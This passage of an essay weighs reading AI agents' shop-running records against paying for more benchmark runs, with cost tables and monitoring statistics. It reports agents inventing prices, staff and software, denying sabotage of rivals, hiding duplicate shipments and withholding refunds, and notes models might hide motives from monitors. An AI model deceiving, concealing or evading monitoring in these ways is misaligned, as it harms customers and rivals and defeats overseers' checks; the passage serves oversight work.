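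The experts who choose ideas for A/B tests do somewhat better, but they are wrong most of the time. Companies usually build and test an idea because somebody expects it to work, yet the success rates that Kohavi and colleagues collected ranged from 8% to 33%. These rates probably understate what the experts know, since a mature website has already adopted the obvious improvements and nobody tests the obviously bad ideas.

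The Nigerian judges read plans, whereas the record of a run shows what an agent did. A reader can see that an agent tried to restock a machine with goods that hadn't arrived, or quoted a price it had never paid, without having to predict what customers will like. Readers are likely to be much more reliable at spotting errors like these than at judging whether a new product range will sell. An owner could use sales figures to learn what customers like, and ask readers to list factual errors, broken promises and ignored information.

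Knowing the result can distort even this kind of reading. The same bold order looks reckless or shrewd depending on whether the shop later lost money. The owner can give the record, without the final balance, to two people who review it separately. If they disagree about which decisions were mistakes, the owner shouldn't rely much on either judgment.

### AI systems as readers

AI models can read far more than people can, and Andon Labs already uses them to monitor its real vending machines. Its 2025 safety report describes two stages. While the shop is running, one set of models reads short, overlapping stretches of messages and reports obvious misconduct. The overlap makes it more likely that two related messages are read together. From time to time, a more capable model rereads the history in much longer chunks.

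The short stretches save money, but Andon Labs acknowledges that a model often can't determine from them whether the agent is being truthful. Claude Opus 5.5's invented soda price came thirteen steps after the real one, so a stretch of forty messages could contain both. But Claude Opus 4.6 sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, so a stretch containing only the denial would not show that it was false.

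Some false statements can't be detected from an agent's messages alone. One agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve, and it supplied a plausible list of the program's inputs when an Andon Labs founder questioned it. A reviewer would need the agent's real list of tools to know that the program didn't exist. An agent's reasoning can also help, as when another agent invented four members of a pricing team and its reasoning showed it choosing their names. Andon Labs warns that more capable models might realise that people monitor their written output and keep their real motives out of it.

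False alarms create extra work. A record of 4,500 messages, split into stretches of 40 that each overlap the next by half, gives about 224 stretches. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them, a person has to check two or three harmless stretches. At 5%, there are eleven to check, which takes more than seven hours at a minute per message. The reviewer will also miss some mistakes. If it has an 80% chance of catching each serious mistake and the record contains four, it has only a 41% chance of catching them all.

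An owner can measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting mistakes in old records. As with clean runs, the owner needs at least 59. If the reviewer finds all 59, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of mistakes like the planted ones, but an agent's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

### The cost of reading and the cost of rerunning

An owner can learn about the agent by having a record read or by paying for more runs, so the two can be compared on price. The comparison below assumes that a Vending-Bench 2 record has 4,500 messages and that a retail expert charges $60 an hour and reads one message a minute. It also assumes that the record contains 60 large payments or sudden changes in cash, and that the expert spends five minutes on each.

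A further run multiplies the odds that an agent is strong rather than mediocre by exp(d²/2) in a typical case. If reading costs C and a run costs c, the same money buys C/c runs, so reading is the better purchase only if its likelihood ratio is above

exp(C·d² / 2c).

The table gives this break-even ratio for d = 0.5, using Andon Labs' costs per run of $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

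| What the expert reads | Hours | Cost | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 75 | $4,500 | 223 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| One message in ten, at random | 7.5 | $450 | 1.7 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Large payments and sudden cash changes | 5 | $300 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Reading everything is a poor use of money with a model as cheap as GPT-6 Sol. The $4,500 it costs would pay for 43 more runs, and to be worth more than those runs, the reading would have to turn up evidence 223 times as likely with a strong agent as with a mediocre one. Reading only the large payments and cash changes needs a ratio of 1.4, which a single informative finding could provide. The ratios also depend on how different the agents are. At d = 1, each run is more informative, and reading every message would need a ratio of 16 to be worth more than further runs of GPT-6 Astra.

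The case for reading the record is much stronger for real shops. Another quarter at Andon Market's rent would cost $22,500 before wages or stock, so reading a record of the same length in full pays for itself at a ratio of only 1.03. The expert would also finish in about two weeks, whereas another quarter would take three months.

The two partial readings miss different things. A random tenth of the messages has a 10% chance of including a mistake that appears in one message, but an 88% chance of including at least one example of a habit that appears in twenty. Checking large payments would catch an expensive mistake such as Project Vend's metal cubes, but it would miss withheld refunds because they leave no payment to examine. A search for the word "refund" would find most of those in minutes.

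A person who reads every message will still skip most of what the model wrote if the record includes its full reasoning. Andon Labs says that models produce 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year. Reading 80 million tokens would take about 4,000 hours, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. An AI reviewer that charged $1 per million tokens would cost $80. If overlapping stretches made it read everything twice, it would cost $160, which is more than the $104 for another run of GPT-6 Sol.

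If the owner has records from several runs, it is usually better to read part of each than all of one, because mistakes within a run can share a cause. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, and every later shipment it hid followed from that decision. In the 75 hours it takes to read one complete record, an expert could check the large payments and cash changes in fifteen. If the expert found no serious mistakes in the fifteen, and would have noticed any, the owner could be 95% confident that such mistakes occur in fewer than about 18% of runs. If the expert instead read one complete record and found none, the owner could only be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than 95% of runs.
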